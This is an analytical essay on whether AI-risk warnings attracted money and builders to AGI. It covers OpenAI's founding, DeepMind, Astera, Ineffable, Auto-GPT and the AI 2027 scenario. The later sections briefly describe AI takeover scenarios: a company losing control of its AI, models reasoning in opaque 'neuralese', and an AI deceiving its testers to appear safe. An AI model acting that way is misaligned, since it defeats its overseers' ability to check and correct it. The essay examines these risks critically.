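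Altman accepted the warning but also believed that nobody could stop AI and that Google was the wrong organisation to build it. Anyone who holds all three beliefs has a reason to start a company. A writer who warns about AI has little control over whether readers hold the other two, and readers who are convinced of the danger but think AI can't be stopped are likely to be drawn into building it.

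Musk tells a simpler story. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified in April 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports. Page meant that Musk unfairly preferred humans to digital forms of life. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. That doesn't fit the emails:

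| 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman proposes a new AI lab to Musk |
| 24 June | Altman sets out its mission and governance, and Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July | Page and Musk quarrel at the party, according to Metz and colleagues |
| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board meets for the first time, at SpaceX, with Musk present |
| 11 December | OpenAI launches |

According to these dates, Musk had agreed to the plan before Page insulted him. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013, which would make Musk's version possible. Either way, a memory that Musk has retold for years and repeated in a lawsuit is weaker evidence than emails written at the time. One LessWrong commenter guesses that Musk would have found another objection to a rival if Page had been more polite.

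The emails also link fear of DeepMind to particular spending decisions. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was preparing to announce OpenAI with $100 million in funding. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to the budgets of Google and Facebook, so he wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. When Altman heard in December that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay, and the founding team's salaries went from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He told Brockman to offer new recruits even more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind."

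Musk's fear was partly about who would control AI. He worried about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and in April 2016 he said that OpenAI existed to keep AI's power widely distributed. Altman gave a similar reason in court in May 2026, saying that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). Yudkowsky, however, warned mainly about an AI that nobody could control. Having several competing labs might help prevent a tyrant from dominating through an obedient AI, but it makes things worse if the danger is the AI itself.

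In January 2016, someone raised roughly this objection with Musk in an email about OpenAI's promises to give its work away. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Altman had earlier planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders therefore knew the arguments for withholding dangerous research and used some of them, but still decided to do the research.

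Even these emails need careful reading, because Altman was asking a very rich man for help. In a review of Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography written with Altman's cooperation, Tim Wu describes Altman as "leveraging Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money". If Wu is right, Altman's talk of danger is better evidence of what motivated Musk than of what motivated Altman. It would still support the claim that fear brought in money, and Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million.

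The trial did not settle anyone's motives. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a struggle for control of the company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk arguing that AI would kill everyone unless people kept it away from anyone trying to profit from it, and later acknowledging that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

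### Altman's compliment

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside the range of respectable ideas, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

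Some claims in Altman's statement, which people often quote as a confession on the field's behalf, are better supported than others. Independent accounts support the claim about DeepMind's funding. Altman is a direct witness to what interested him and his colleagues, although he was describing it about eight years later. In their 2015 emails about OpenAI, Altman and Musk give Google and DeepMind as reasons for acting and do not mention Yudkowsky. His influence could have reached Altman earlier, through Bostrom's book or Altman's contacts at MIRI, so the emails don't contradict or confirm Altman's description of that influence as "critical".

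Altman's ranking of Yudkowsky above everyone else is hard to believe, because it implies that Yudkowsky did more than the researchers who made deep learning work or the engineers who made the chips.

Altman also may have had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had been attacking companies like his in public, and Smoking Robot read the post as a counter-attack. Calling the best-known critic of AGI its greatest promoter makes his criticism easier to dismiss. Altman could equally have meant the post as praise, since he thought it safer for AGI to arrive soon and develop gradually.

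Yudkowsky's own view is not entirely clear. One LessWrong commenter wrote that, by his own admission, Yudkowsky had mainly succeeded in interesting people in AI and helping both companies come into existence, which by his standards made everything much worse. Another commenter only vaguely remembered him saying anything like that. On Twitter, Yudkowsky blamed Musk, writing that people had begun to cooperate before OpenAI and that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In that account, the harm came from Musk responding to the danger in a way Yudkowsky had not recommended.

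### AI without the warnings

Nobody can observe a world in which Yudkowsky stayed silent, so the closest comparison is the large amount of money that went into AI at the same time for other reasons.

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton instead held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. The price for three people with no product was about twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind two years earlier. The bidders wanted the people behind a striking result, and warnings about superintelligence played no obvious part.

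Computing power and commercial interest were also growing without help from the warnings. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, partly to develop deep learning on Microsoft's cloud service. Musk testified that Google had long had all the money, computers and talent by then, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, but it also implies that AI was advancing quickly before he acted.

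Hinton's case suggests that warnings don't always decide what researchers do. Bostrom once asked him why he worked on AI if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Someone with that motive can take up AI research without having heard a warning, and may carry on after hearing one.

The warnings may have changed what AI research aimed for. Google and Baidu could use better image recognition straight away, whereas DeepMind was raising money for AGI when most researchers considered the subject disreputable. If AGI would otherwise have remained a fringe aim for years, the early money mattered a good deal. But Thiel already thought AI was too mainstream by late 2012, so his support may have been hard to replace for only about two years.

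Delaying one company by two years also delays AGI by much less than two years. Suppose DeepMind did a tenth of the world's useful work towards AGI in that time, and nobody else would have done it sooner. Losing two years of its work would then delay AGI by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The tenth is invented, and the calculation leaves out everything DeepMind caused other people to do. Those reactions could easily matter more, since fear of DeepMind was one of the reasons OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then pushed Google to hurry. Christiano and his critic put the effect of ChatGPT alone at between one and 16 weeks, so an estimate for the whole company should probably be higher, unless another company would have taken its place.

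The longer the chain of reactions, the less of it we can fairly attribute to the original warning. Yudkowsky's introduction may have saved DeepMind a long search for funding, but it did not make Google buy the company or make Musk dislike the buyer.

### Were worried founders better than the alternatives?

Some people accept that warnings helped to create these companies and think the result was good. The LessWrong commenter who only vaguely remembered Yudkowsky's admission had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies like Google and Facebook that gave no thought to the danger. On this view, if AGI was coming anyway, it is better that people influenced by Yudkowsky are building it.

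DeepMind's sale to Google gives this view some support. The founders insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and put their AGI work under an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Facebook offered them more money but would not accept the conditions, so they turned it down. Founders who had never thought about AI risk seem very unlikely to have given up money for those conditions.

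Such arrangements could do little about rivalry, as the board soon showed. It first met at SpaceX in August 2015, seven weeks after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for a competing lab. Reid Hoffman, an investor who, like Musk, went on to back OpenAI, also attended. Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith, and that they used what they heard about its plans against Hassabis, who had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project.

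Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who disclosed his financial interest, defended Altman's record on safety as "far from perfect" but much better than the next most likely outcome. In 2019 he had strongly opposed commercialising AI because he feared what it would do to the company's incentives, so he was not simply repeating a long-held view. But his defence, like the commenter's, depends on what the alternative would have been. A careful company is an improvement on a careless one that builds AGI in the same year, but it may not be an improvement on having no AGI company for several more years.

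The founders who started companies because of fears about AI also kept splitting up and competing with each other. Dario Amodei and other researchers thought OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. They asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left to found Anthropic in 2021 with about 15 engineers and scientists. Two years later, Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The release of ChatGPT did most to start the commercial race, and according to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

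Warnings also brought in people who resisted the race to build AGI. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey — Summary* describes Thiel telling Altman in late 2023 that people who believed AI could destroy humanity had become part of OpenAI. Soon afterwards, board members dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI for everyone's benefit. But the company was by then worth over $80 billion, and the people with a stake in it had more power than those who had first worried about AI's dangers. Investors pressured the board, employees threatened to leave with Altman, and he was back in five days.

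### Einstein's letter

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the original Manhattan Project, which Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI" was named after, but he first tried to keep the subject quiet. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish measurements of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, because the number would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements in April. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

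Szilard then warned his own side by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was now conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists and help find money for their experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000. The full bomb programme began only in 1942, after British physicists calculated that a bomb was practical.

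Einstein's case closely resembles OpenAI's in that he and Altman both argued that a dangerous technology was coming and that the wrong people might get it first. In both cases the rival was also doing less than people feared. By 1942 Germany had decided not to attempt a bomb in time for the war, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind did not create AGI in that time, though a forecast of just over 10% allows for that.

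The comparison with Yudkowsky is much weaker. Einstein wrote privately to the one person who could start a national programme and asked for research, whereas Yudkowsky warned the public and, after changing his mind about AI, asked for caution. A bomb also had no commercial market, so without a warning, a government might have done nothing for some time. AI companies could expect customers whether or not anyone warned them about extinction.

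### An al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained an April 1999 memo from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's closest associate, to the group's military chief. Writing about chemical and biological weapons, Zawahiri said that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply people could make them from easily available materials. American officials had been saying so in public for some time. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city.

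This is better evidence than Altman's post that a warning can attract the wrong attention. Zawahiri was writing to a colleague in secret and had no reason to flatter or annoy the people who had warned about the weapons. It is also a clear example of an attention hazard, because the basic facts were already public. But he was explaining his change of mind while trying to persuade the colleague to start a programme, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for one. He might also have been influenced by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and had tried to use anthrax. Al-Qaeda went on to recruit scientists and equip a laboratory, but it never carried out a biological attack.

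The warning interested Zawahiri because it claimed that the weapons were easy to make. AI warnings can attract people in the same way when they claim that AGI is near, as Legg's talk did. Somebody who wants to build it first may remember the predicted date but not the danger. The motives are very different, though. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill people, so a weapon seemed more useful the more frightening it sounded. Hassabis and Altman wanted AI for its benefits and said they hoped to avoid the harm, so a warning could interest them only if it also convinced them that AGI was possible, powerful or about to be controlled by somebody else.

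## Has money followed the particular designs that researchers described?

Yudkowsky's warnings helped DeepMind find its first investor, but they didn't include instructions for building AGI. A researcher who describes a particular design also risks leading readers to fund it. Safety researchers have written about three designs that later attracted a lot of money: reinforcement learning from experience (including versions inspired by the brain), AI that automates AI research, and language-model agents.

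The money came after the writing, but investors might have funded all three without reading any safety research. Stronger evidence than timing would be a founder's account of where the idea came from, ideally in a private document from the time. A citation of a safety researcher in an investor pitch or technical paper could also be evidence. Hiring is harder to interpret, since a company may hire a safety researcher because it had already decided to build what the researcher worries about.

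Byrnes coined his own terms, such as "steering subsystem", so if one appeared in a start-up's pitch, it should be fairly easy to trace to him. If none did, the founders might still have used his ideas under other names, or they and Byrnes might have drawn on the same older research.

### David Silver's superlearner

In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, had left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion that April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first big investment).

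Silver wants to build a "superlearner", which would discover everything it knows through its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested, and emphasise that the system will involve "No pre-training. No imitation." In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures looks forward to a system that rediscovers humanity's greatest inventions without human data and then goes beyond them.

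This is close to Byrnes's capability insight that imitating people keeps language models fairly safe but also limits them. The investors like the design for the same reason Byrnes fears it. But Silver didn't need to learn this from Byrnes. In 2017, two years before Byrnes began blogging about AGI safety, Silver's team published AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying any human games. In 2021, Silver and three colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence.

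This investment has a documented link to an essay, but Silver co-wrote the essay. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), he and Rich Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience. Sequoia used the essay's title in the headline of its announcement. In a reply listed in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes argued that the approach had an unsolved alignment problem. In July 2026, three months after Ineffable's funding round, he complained in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that many companies were enthusiastically trying to build AGI this way. Both times, Byrnes was responding to something already under way.

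Ineffable's recruitment also suggests that it relies on Silver's own contacts and record. Of the six "cofounders" it added by September 2026, four came from Google DeepMind. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. No known document ties Ineffable's funding to Byrnes or any other safety researcher. But Byrnes and Silver both build on decades of reinforcement learning research, and Byrnes uses Silver's game-playing systems as examples.

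Flourish, a start-up developing brain-inspired models, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Flourish's main stated aim is to save energy. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut this more than tenfold. Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to need little computing power, but the brain's efficiency is textbook knowledge, and Flourish's founders include a prominent neuroscientist, Thomas Reardon. The only connection between Flourish's funding and Byrnes's warnings is that the funding came later.

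### Astera's two roles

If Byrnes's writing did attract money to brain-like AGI, the likeliest route is through his employer. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, founded the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that has supported Byrnes's research since August 2022. Astera also pays other people to build the kind of AI that Byrnes worries about:

| Date | Who leads the work | Commitment over a decade | Aim |
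|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for her work on how the brain recognises faces | more than $600 million | To learn how the brain produces perception, thought and conscious experience |
| February 2026 | Dileep George, previously at Google DeepMind | more than $1 billion | To build AGI on principles taken from the brain |

Astera (2025) announced the first commitment, and McCaleb (2026) announced the second in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. McCaleb's main reason is that nearly everyone else is scaling up transformers and neglecting other approaches. He says current systems, unlike people, can't plan over long periods, keep learning from experience or learn from a handful of examples. Two days earlier, in *Sharpening Astera's focus* (2026), he and his co-founder Seemay Chou argued that philanthropy suits risky work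 with long timelines, which governments and markets tend to neglect.

McCaleb's announcement doesn't mention Byrnes. McCaleb's list of what current systems lack resembles Byrnes's account of the limits of language models, but many other AI researchers have made similar lists. McCaleb hopes that brain-inspired systems will be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive." Byrnes expects nearly the opposite unless somebody works out the right reward function. McCaleb may have reached his view without Byrnes, or he may have accepted Byrnes's account of why the design would be powerful and rejected the warning. People who favour withholding threat models worry about the second possibility, but nothing McCaleb has published shows that it happened.

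George had his own route to the idea, and his interest in the cortex is much older than Byrnes's blog. In the 2000s he helped develop Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory of how the cortex learns, at the company Numenta. He later worked on brain-inspired vision systems at Vicarious.

Astera may also have hired Byrnes because it already expected brain-like AGI and wanted someone to work on its safety. In 2025 Astera described Obelisk, its brain-inspired AI lab, in *AGI Program* and promised to consider safety carefully before releasing code or results. It also said that learning whether one brain-like design was much safer or more dangerous than another could be extremely valuable.

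Some evidence suggests that Byrnes influenced the lab's thinking about safety. *What is Obelisk's research agenda?*, a short description written in the third person, says that the lab was considering "Controlled AGI" and "Social-instinct AGI" as possible solutions. Both terms come from Byrnes's series. But its writer might have attributed Byrnes's agenda to the lab because Byrnes worked for the same institute. Even if the description is accurate, it concerns how to align a brain-like AGI and doesn't explain why McCaleb paid for one.

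In July 2026, Astera's newer description of the programme, *Neuro-AI*, no longer included the promise to weigh safety before publication. Astera may still weigh safety, but McCaleb had said in February that AGI research would benefit more from work spread across the field than from "locking insights away." Astera says its purpose is to get to the future faster. Byrnes, still a research fellow there in September 2026, hopes that attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex will keep failing, but Astera funds such attempts and wants to share the results.

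This arrangement also has advantages. If George's team gets far enough to need a safe reward function, it will have a colleague who has spent years on the question.

Astera's $1 billion comes to about $100 million a year, which is very little by the standards of companies that train large language models, but it could be plenty if Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI. He guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, Astera could afford 100 of them, and they could finish that research in less than four months if they could divide it up perfectly. By Byrnes's estimates, then, influencing a single wealthy funder could matter a great deal.

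### What Adam Marblestone carried to developers

Adam Marblestone has done more than anyone else on record to bring Byrnes's ideas to AI developers. He used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, which develops tools for science. Byrnes thanks him as a collaborator who reads his drafts. Marblestone wrote the Asterisk essay about Byrnes's model of the brain, and in December 2025 he explained the model on a podcast whose guests have included many leading AI researchers. In the episode, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel asks how people learn so much from so little data.

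Marblestone said he was "recently obsessed" with Byrnes's theories and offered them as an answer to Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had said on the same podcast that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. The puzzle is that genes can't contain a description of a podcast or a famous scientist, yet a podcast guest can feel ashamed of misquoting a famous scientist.

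Byrnes's answer involves learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose a small, dark thing scuttles towards a child. A circuit in the brainstem detects the movement and makes the child flinch. Another part of the brain then learns to predict flinching from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, that concept becomes a good predictor, so the child may later shudder on hearing that there is a spider on their back. An innate reaction has become attached to a learned concept, although the genes that built the brainstem contain nothing about language. In the same way, simple innate reactions to faces and friendly contact might become attached to ideas like friendship and status.

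Marblestone shares Byrnes's interest in alignment, but on the podcast he also presented the brain's reward functions as a possible way to make AI more capable. He suggested that evolution had built many specific training signals for different parts of the brain and stages of development, while AI developers prefer a few mathematically simple ones. Patel added that if each reward function took only a line of code, a thousand would fit easily into the genome, which might explain how so little genetic information can build such an efficient learner.

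The podcast is subtitled "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture." Byrnes instead uses the phrase "secret sauce" for the cortex. He developed much of this account of reward to help with alignment, but Marblestone presented it to AI developers as what they were missing. If Marblestone is right about its importance, Byrnes has underestimated the risk of publishing it.

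No AI developer is known to have built or funded anything because of the podcast or the essay. Marblestone had a similar idea before he came across Byrnes's work, proposing in 2016 that the brain trains different parts of the cortex with many specialised cost functions. He also thinks the overall picture overlaps with Yann LeCun's. Developers could have learned about the importance of training signals from Marblestone or LeCun. Byrnes mainly added the connection to alignment and the account of how innate signals get attached to learned concepts.

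Marblestone has also tried to direct money towards the parts of the brain that Byrnes would like people to study first. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. If a government or charity paid for such maps because of this proposal, that would be a documented case of a safety argument influencing which part of a design gets funding. Astera's new programmes seem to focus more on perception, learning and planning.

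### AI that automates AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's safety team until April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. He wrote that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also complained that AI companies protected their algorithms badly and that China could easily steal them.

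Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm at the same time, with initial backing from the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm, also called Situational Awareness, offered investors a chance to profit from the future the essay predicted, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. This is clear evidence that a former safety researcher's ideas attracted money.

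But most of the money didn't go to automated AI research. The fund mainly bought shares in companies that make chips, supply electricity or run data centres, which would benefit if AI grew quickly by almost any method. And when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholder, not the company. The purchase may push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise money later, but this has a much weaker effect than giving a start-up $1 billion to spend on research.

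Some newer companies want to automate AI research. Kahn lists Recursive Superintelligence and Core Automation among the "neolabs", mostly start-ups from the past two years that are trying to build superintelligence. That makes them newer than Aschenbrenner's essay, but no known document ties their funding to him or to any other safety researcher.

The founders could have got the idea of automating AI research from many places. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine smarter than people would design still better machines. He considered such a machine both extremely valuable and potentially dangerous. The idea has since been well known to both people who want to build superintelligence and people who fear it. AI companies also have an obvious commercial reason to automate research, because they employ many expensive researchers. If *Situational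 Awareness* made a difference, it probably did so by persuading investors that automation was close. The founders' pitches to investors could show whether they used its forecasts.

### The makers of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Auto-GPT, a language-model agent, is the best-documented case of a safety researcher's work inspiring a particular design. In March 2023, the Alignment Research Center described early tests in which it had put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model reason step by step, run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a similar loop. He later told the center's evaluators that their description had inspired him.

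In October 2023, investors put $12 million into a company Richards had set up around Auto-GPT. So there is testimony linking the safety test to the agent that investors funded. But the evaluators' description may not have been his only inspiration. In interviews at the time, Richards said he was frustrated that AI models struggled with long-term planning, and that he had first wanted a program to email him the day's AI news.

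Other people were thinking of the same design. Two days before Auto-GPT appeared, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published his plan for the agent that became BabyAGI. He had seen people ask ChatGPT to act as their business partner and wondered whether an AI could start a company by itself. His agent kept a list of tasks, completed the first one, used the result to add new tasks, and reordered the list. He built it with LangChain, an existing toolkit for connecting language models to other software. If the evaluators had said nothing, Richards might have built something else, but the public would still have had a popular agent to copy that spring.

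### How strong each link is

| Possible link | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Auto-GPT | Richards's own account | Documented influence |
| *Situational Awareness* and the fund | The same person wrote one and founded the other | Documented influence, but mostly on investment in chips, power and data centres |
| Byrnes and Marblestone | Marblestone's own account | Documented influence, with no known investment |
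| Byrnes and Astera's $1 billion | Astera employs him | Shared sources, with influence possible |
| Byrnes and Ineffable | Both draw on reinforcement learning research | Shared sources |
| Byrnes and Flourish | Dates | Sequence in time |
| *Situational Awareness* and the neolabs | Dates, and an idea from 1965 | Sequence in time, perhaps shared sources |

Richards could copy what the evaluators had done because the model already existed and the loop around it was simple. He needed no investors until he had something to show them. Nobody can do the same with Byrnes's account of the brain, because the main learning algorithm is missing. Someone who wants to build a brain-like AGI has to raise money for years of research, and funders have so far preferred people with a record of building AI systems or studying the brain in a laboratory. A blog post is therefore less likely to decide where the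 money goes, although it could still influence someone who already has such a record.

It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of documents about the newer companies. OpenAI's founding emails became public only through a lawsuit years later. Silver's early messages to his investors and McCaleb's discussions with the researchers he hired are still private.

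## Does a convincing warning need the mechanism?

A safety researcher who leaves technical details out of a warning gives builders and investors less to use, but may also convince fewer people. Two well-known warnings from 2025 differ in how much technical detail they include. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, describes month by month how an AI company might automate its own research and then lose control of its AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September, argues mostly from general principles.

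### What people can do with a specific claim

Critics can test a specific claim and sometimes find a mistake in it. Peter Johnson examined one of the models behind *AI 2027*'s dates. He complained that it assumed a trend accelerating so strongly that it would predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, admitted in its account of the scenario's reception that it had built this part of the model quickly and roughly. It still considered the trend a real possibility, and said it had relied more on a second method. Critics could not have found the problem if the forecasters had published only a date.

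A specific claim also gives other researchers a problem to work on. The forecasters estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but a year or so if AI sped up the research about 250 times. Steve Newman, one of their critics, pointed out that nearly every part of the work would have to speed up by that much. If 1% of it still went at the old speed, the research as a whole could go at most 100 times as fast, because 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Ryan Greenblatt answered that if AI systems were better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the work would stay at the old speed. He thought the real limit might be computing power, so the important question was how much more a better researcher could learn from the same chips.

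Officials need warnings about dangers they can act on. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan depends on inspecting data centres. Its forecasters estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A government can respond by disputing these estimates or by hiring inspectors.

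But none of these people needed to know how to build the AI. Johnson and Newman were checking assumptions about speed, and an inspector can count chips without understanding the models that run on them. Someone who opposes detailed warnings could accept all three examples and still want researchers to describe only the outcome and the type of system. Each step from outcomes toward code tells a builder more, but it may not persuade anyone the previous step didn't.

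Details also make a story less likely to be true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Eli Lifland said that he and his co-authors had chosen one specific goal for the AI in *AI 2027* although they gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He knew that including unlikely events makes a scenario easier to criticize. But if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will more likely than not happen within two years, so a scenario that always picks the most likely next event will be too uneventful to be realistic.

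### How much *AI 2027* reveals

Most of the technology in *AI 2027* was already in use or an obvious next step. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds larger data centres and trains agents to write code, which help it develop better agents. By January 2027 it is training its newest model almost continuously, with reinforcement learning on video games, coding and research tasks. It also spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

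Two later steps are more like capability insights. The models begin to use "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers back to themselves instead of words. They also learn from their own slow, compute-intensive attempts at hard problems, using a method that grew out of Paul Christiano's amplification. Both ideas were public, and researchers at Meta had already experimented with something like neuralese. An AI company could mainly have learned that a team including a former OpenAI researcher considered the two techniques promising, so describing them was an attention hazard at most.

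The scenario's authors write in the introduction that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they have no desire to hype AI. In a footnote, they deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the scenario will not happen. These statements don't address whether the technical steps could help someone building AI. The authors wanted to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" because claims about the future are often vague. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

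Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it, and the forecasters gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. One reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay powerful AI into the next decade. The forecasters replied that each event might be unlikely, but that at least one would probably happen. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be 66%. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praised the emphasis on AI that improves itself but thought that only the ending in which everyone dies was realistic.

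Readers remembered the year in the title better than any other detail, but it also caused misunderstandings. By the time the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI capabilities had moved to 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it later still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that people treat the scenario as unusually fast, at about the 80th percentile. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that it had considered 2027 the most likely single year and that it did not know when AGI would arrive.

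### When a scenario reads as a plan

The blogger SE Gyges read *AI 2027* as "a variation of an OpenAI business plan". In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a reply to a critic on LessWrong, Gyges pointed out that the fictional leading company closely resembles OpenAI. In the more hopeful ending, the US president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the company's American rivals and sells the company most of their computing power. China's AI is always misaligned, so safety and American victory seem to require the same things. Gyges accepted that the authors might not have intended a recommendation but thought people had taken the scenario as one.

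Gyges's main evidence was an interview with the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario. The interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue during an American pause. Gyges concluded that the scenario had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. Another reader thought it had succeeded, because Vance didn't dismiss the idea even though Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. Nobody recorded what Vance thought before he read the scenario, so the interview can't show whether it changed his mind.

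This complaint is about the plot, not the technology. The story would be just as much about beating China if neuralese and every other technical detail were removed.

Two years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, had warned in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) that people could react to AI warnings in this way. He distinguished two ways of seeing the problem. In the "caution frame", a furious race to build powerful AI could leave everyone worse off. In the "competition frame", the main question is whether the right people build it first.

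He described how a message could go wrong. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could be extremely powerful and very dangerous. You start with its power, since otherwise your friend has no reason to care about the danger. But the power is much easier to understand, so your friend accepts only that half of the argument and decides to help build AI before somebody worse does. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk show a similar pattern, although Altman had accepted the danger too.

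Karnofsky thought it risky to tell people only that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon. He preferred to explain why a misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including its builders, and why an AI that deceives its testers could look safe when it isn't. He wanted people to understand these points well enough to discuss them in detail, instead of just agreeing that AI safety matters.

He advises explaining more about why AI might do harm and putting less emphasis on how powerful it would be. Researchers can usually do this without revealing a new design. It is harder for Byrnes, because his argument that a brain-like AGI might not care about people depends on how its learning algorithm and reward function work together.

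### Arguing from principle

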